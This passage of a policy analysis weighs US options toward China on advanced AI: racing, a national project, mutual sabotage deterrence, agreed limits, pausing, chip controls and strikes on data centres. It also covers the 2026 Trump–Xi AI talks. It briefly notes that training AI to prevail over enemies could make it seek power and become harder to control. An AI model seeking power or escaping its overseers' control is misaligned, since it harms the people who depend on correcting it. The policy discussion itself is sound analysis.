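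Hendrycks and his colleagues object that rivals would see a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and sabotage it. Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy. A modern one would need congressional funding and some of the largest data centres in the world. It would also show Chinese analysts which American project is a bid for superintelligence, something they now find difficult to determine.

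A single project could be spread across the companies' existing sites, but it would have one management and probably much of the same software, so an intruder could do more damage. If China had a 30% chance of disabling any one laboratory for six months, its chance of disabling four equally advanced laboratories would be under 1% if the attempts were independent. They would not be fully independent, because the laboratories share chip suppliers and some equipment. Even so, a single project would need much better security than any of the four to be as hard to stop. Government money and counter-intelligence might provide that security, though not quickly.

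A moderate Chinese capacity to threaten US AI infrastructure is a bigger problem for a government project than for a race between private companies, because the project would give Beijing a stronger reason to attack and fewer organisations to disrupt. A strong capacity would probably rule out a government project. But a government project is safer in one respect, because Washington could halt it or let inspectors in as part of a deal.

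### Accepting mutual vulnerability

Washington could also tacitly accept MAIM, the mutual threat of sabotage. It would protect its laboratories against criminals, hold back from fully automated AI research and expect Beijing to do the same without a signed agreement.

Unlike racing, this policy works better the greater China's capacity to attack. If that capacity is weak, the United States would leave its networks open to Chinese spies and get no real restraint in return. Delaney's figures put the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down at about 25%, so the threat does not seem to be a reliable restraint either.

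*Against racing to AGI* takes deterrence seriously but doubts that it would be stable. Leaders on both sides would have to believe beforehand that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, and a government that didn't understand this might make such a bid and be sabotaged. Each country might also train its AI to prevail over a powerful enemy, which could encourage the AI to seek power in general and make it harder to control. The paper concedes that countries would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and that deterrence might gain time for safety research. It does not conclude whether deterrence is worth the risk.

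Barnett and Scher add that mutual threats of sabotage depend on AI training needing many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects easy to see and disrupt. That could change as algorithms improve. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, the same as for a national project, but the risk of losing control of AI as only medium.

### The case for agreed limits

*Against racing to AGI* argues for an agreement on grounds of national self-interest. It first describes the race as supporters of racing see it. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both race and each scores 2 instead of 3.

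The paper argues that these scores are wrong. Racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI or end up in a war. The winner may not gain lasting dominance either, since rivals can steal its models or sabotage its work. Cooperation would reduce these dangers and let countries develop safety methods together. In its revised version, each country scores 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 3 and its rival 0. A country now does better by racing only if it expects the other to race.

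With the revised scores, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will hold back too. (If that chance is *p*, holding back scores 5*p* on average and racing scores 1 + 2*p*.) The exact threshold means little, because the paper presents only the order of the scores as reliable.

Chinese sabotage could have a similar effect even with the original scores. If successful sabotage would reduce the US score for racing alone to 0, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint once sabotage has more than a 25% chance of success. But if China is racing too, the United States still scores 0 by holding back and more than 0 by racing, unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The threat of sabotage can therefore remove the temptation to break an agreement, but verification is still needed to reduce the fear that the other country will break it.

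In RAND's game-theory paper, Philip Root also examines what would make cooperation possible. He adds powerful new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play to the basic game, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse, even though repeated play usually helps cooperation. Adding dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI to other groups, could make cooperation more likely. In both papers, cooperation depends mainly on danger from AI itself, which would exist even if China could not harm American data centres.

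Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if governments decide to. They would eventually use it to halt frontier AI worldwide, possibly for decades, because they think superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone who considers extinction unlikely would see much less reason for such a long halt, but might still want the means to stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low under this plan, but admit that it would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

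Chipmaking is concentrated in a few factories, which makes American AI vulnerable but would also make an agreement with China to limit AI easier to verify, since inspectors could follow the chips from those factories to large data centres. Agreeing on what to limit would be harder. An equal cap on compute would cost the United States most of its sevenfold lead, while a freeze at present levels would keep China permanently behind. A ban on fully automated AI research might suit both better because it would treat them alike, but inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them.

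Enforcement is another gap. *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a country from cheating, and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The United States and China have already used export controls against each other, and both know that such restrictions hurt. China's control of minerals and America's control of chips could therefore both help to enforce a deal.

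History gives some reason to doubt that a treaty could control AI effectively. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* compares AI with technologies such as the internet, which changed warfare without being weapons. International controls on those technologies have been weaker and less binding than controls on bombs and missiles. A treaty on AI would face the same difficulty, because a data centre can run a hospital's software one day and military research the next.

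### The talks since May 2026

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese government confirmed that they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The main earlier agreement was in 2024, between Xi and President Biden, that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

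In September the leaders met in Washington and named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so diplomats will need another term if they ever want to restrict superintelligence in particular. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, but Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

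Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reported that, according to Bessent, they agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a person involved. That agreement would not prevent an attack on a data centre, since a person could order one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day they met. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at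 the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel may be the most useful result for American infrastructure. If a large data centre failed during a crisis, Washington could ask Beijing about it before deciding how to respond. Beijing might lie, but even a denial would show that it did not want the failure to look like a threat. The channel would be more useful if both governments agreed in advance that it covered suspected sabotage. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that rivals need a reasonably stable relationship before people can build the institutions for living safely with AI. Modest steps like this channel could help build that relationship.

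### Chinese leverage in the negotiations

China's control over supplies has probably made a limited deal more likely. Bessent handles both trade and AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit. Negotiators can therefore offer a concession on minerals in return for one on chips or AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

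Other quarrels could have the same effect. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes how officials hostile to China worked against better relations before the May meeting. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran attack American forces. When the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, Beijing told companies not to comply.

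The 2025 mineral deal shows how vague such bargains can be. *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (White House, 2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China kept its April licensing requirements. Both governments could tolerate this discrepancy because Americans could see whether magnets were arriving. A similarly vague promise about automated AI research would be much more dangerous, since neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping it.

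China's hidden access to American networks is more likely to prevent a deal than to help one. Beijing denies having this access, so it can't offer to give it up, and Washington couldn't verify that it had done so. Each time American investigators find Chinese hackers in another utility, a president will find it harder to defend trusting China on AI. China's export licence requirements do less damage to trust because both sides can see them, and China can relax them in return for concessions.

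An explicit Chinese threat against data centres would probably be worse still. It might persuade American officials that the danger was real, but they would find it hard to sign an agreement that looked like surrender. China is more likely to get limits on AI by offering to accept them too.

### Slowing down alone

The United States could also slow down without waiting for China. Anthropic's training delay is a small example. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and some systems that might lead to it, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

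There is no sign that Chinese threats prompted either the delay or the bill. Still, Casar's narrower ban would cover roughly the research that Hendrycks and Khoja want to treat as a red line. If Congress passed the ban for domestic reasons, it would remove much of China's motive for sabotage without any concession to Beijing.

China's ability to damage data centres has little effect on the option of pausing AI development, because the United States would not be making the bid that China might sabotage. Chinese spying might help by confirming to Beijing that American companies had stopped. How quickly China could catch up matters more. If every American company paused for six weeks, the United States would lose about a quarter of a six-month lead, but at least half of a lead of two to three months. A pause by one company would reduce the lead much less, because its competitors would carry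 on.

The American advantage in compute provides some protection. American companies could stop automating their research but keep buying chips, then resume if China raced ahead. Americans would find this reassuring, but Beijing might worry about how quickly the companies could restart.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that American restraint would itself make China less likely to race, because an American race may convince Beijing that it has no choice. The paper does not say whether the United States should race if China were certain to do so regardless, a scenario it considers unrealistic. That judgment is plausible for now, since Chinese leaders seem to focus little on AGI, but they could change their minds after seeing what American AI can do.

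### Acting against Chinese AI

The United States already restricts chip sales to slow Chinese AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China wanted to develop its own. China's control over minerals makes new restrictions more harmful to the United States, but has not stopped Washington from adding them.

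More drastic action would matter if China were about to reach AGI first. A CNAS paper by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommends that the government hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent this. It also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds, and including AGI in diplomatic talks with Beijing.

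The possible interventions range from diplomacy to bombing. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage its rival's AGI, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers military strikes, including strikes before China had AGI. But *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on a French technology site, reports that Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

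At an online event a week after the publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking data centres because of what they might do in future would be extremely reckless. Both remarks appear in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site. The commentary accepts that a think tank does not make American policy, but argues that discussing strikes openly makes the atmosphere more hostile.

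Hartung's criticism applies to strikes more than to the exercise. Officials who took part in the exercise might discover how little they knew about Chinese laboratories and become more cautious. But publicity is a risk, because Chinese planners can apply Stokes's reasoning to the United States, which is now in the lead, and conclude that a cyberattack on an American laboratory would be fairly safe. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks if China approached superintelligence first, and that Xi might do the same if the United States approached it first.

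The United States is better placed than China to carry out such threats. Destroying a million H100-equivalents in each country at the end of 2025 would have eliminated about half of China's compute but only about 7% of America's. The United States also has bases in Japan and South Korea, and its bombers and submarines can launch conventional missiles from near China, while few Chinese conventional weapons can reach the American mainland.

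American action would therefore be more likely to succeed than Chinese action, but not much safer. China could retaliate by other means, such as cutting off minerals, disrupting American utilities or attacking American forces in Asia. Bombing Chinese data centres would not be a sensible policy even if American ones were protected, because China's nuclear weapons make strikes on its territory extremely dangerous.

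### How much each option depends on China's capacity

These are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that Beijing is willing to use whatever capacity it has.

| Option | Weak capacity | Moderate capacity | Strong capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private racing | Almost no effect | Raises the cost | Could stop it |
| Government project | Raises the cost slightly | Makes it riskier than private racing | Probably rules it out |
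| Accepting mutual vulnerability | Leaves little to gain | Makes it possible but unstable | Makes it hard to avoid |
| Agreed limits | Almost no effect; shared dangers are the main reason to agree | Adds a reason to agree | Adds a strong reason, but a deal may look like surrender |
| Slowing alone | Almost no effect | Adds a benefit, since China has less reason to attack | Adds a larger benefit |
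| Chip controls on China | Almost no effect | Raises the cost through retaliation | May force concessions |
| Cyber sabotage of Chinese AI | Raises the cost slightly | Makes retaliation a serious risk | Probably rules it out |
| Strikes on Chinese AI | Almost no effect; nuclear weapons already make them too dangerous | Same | Same |
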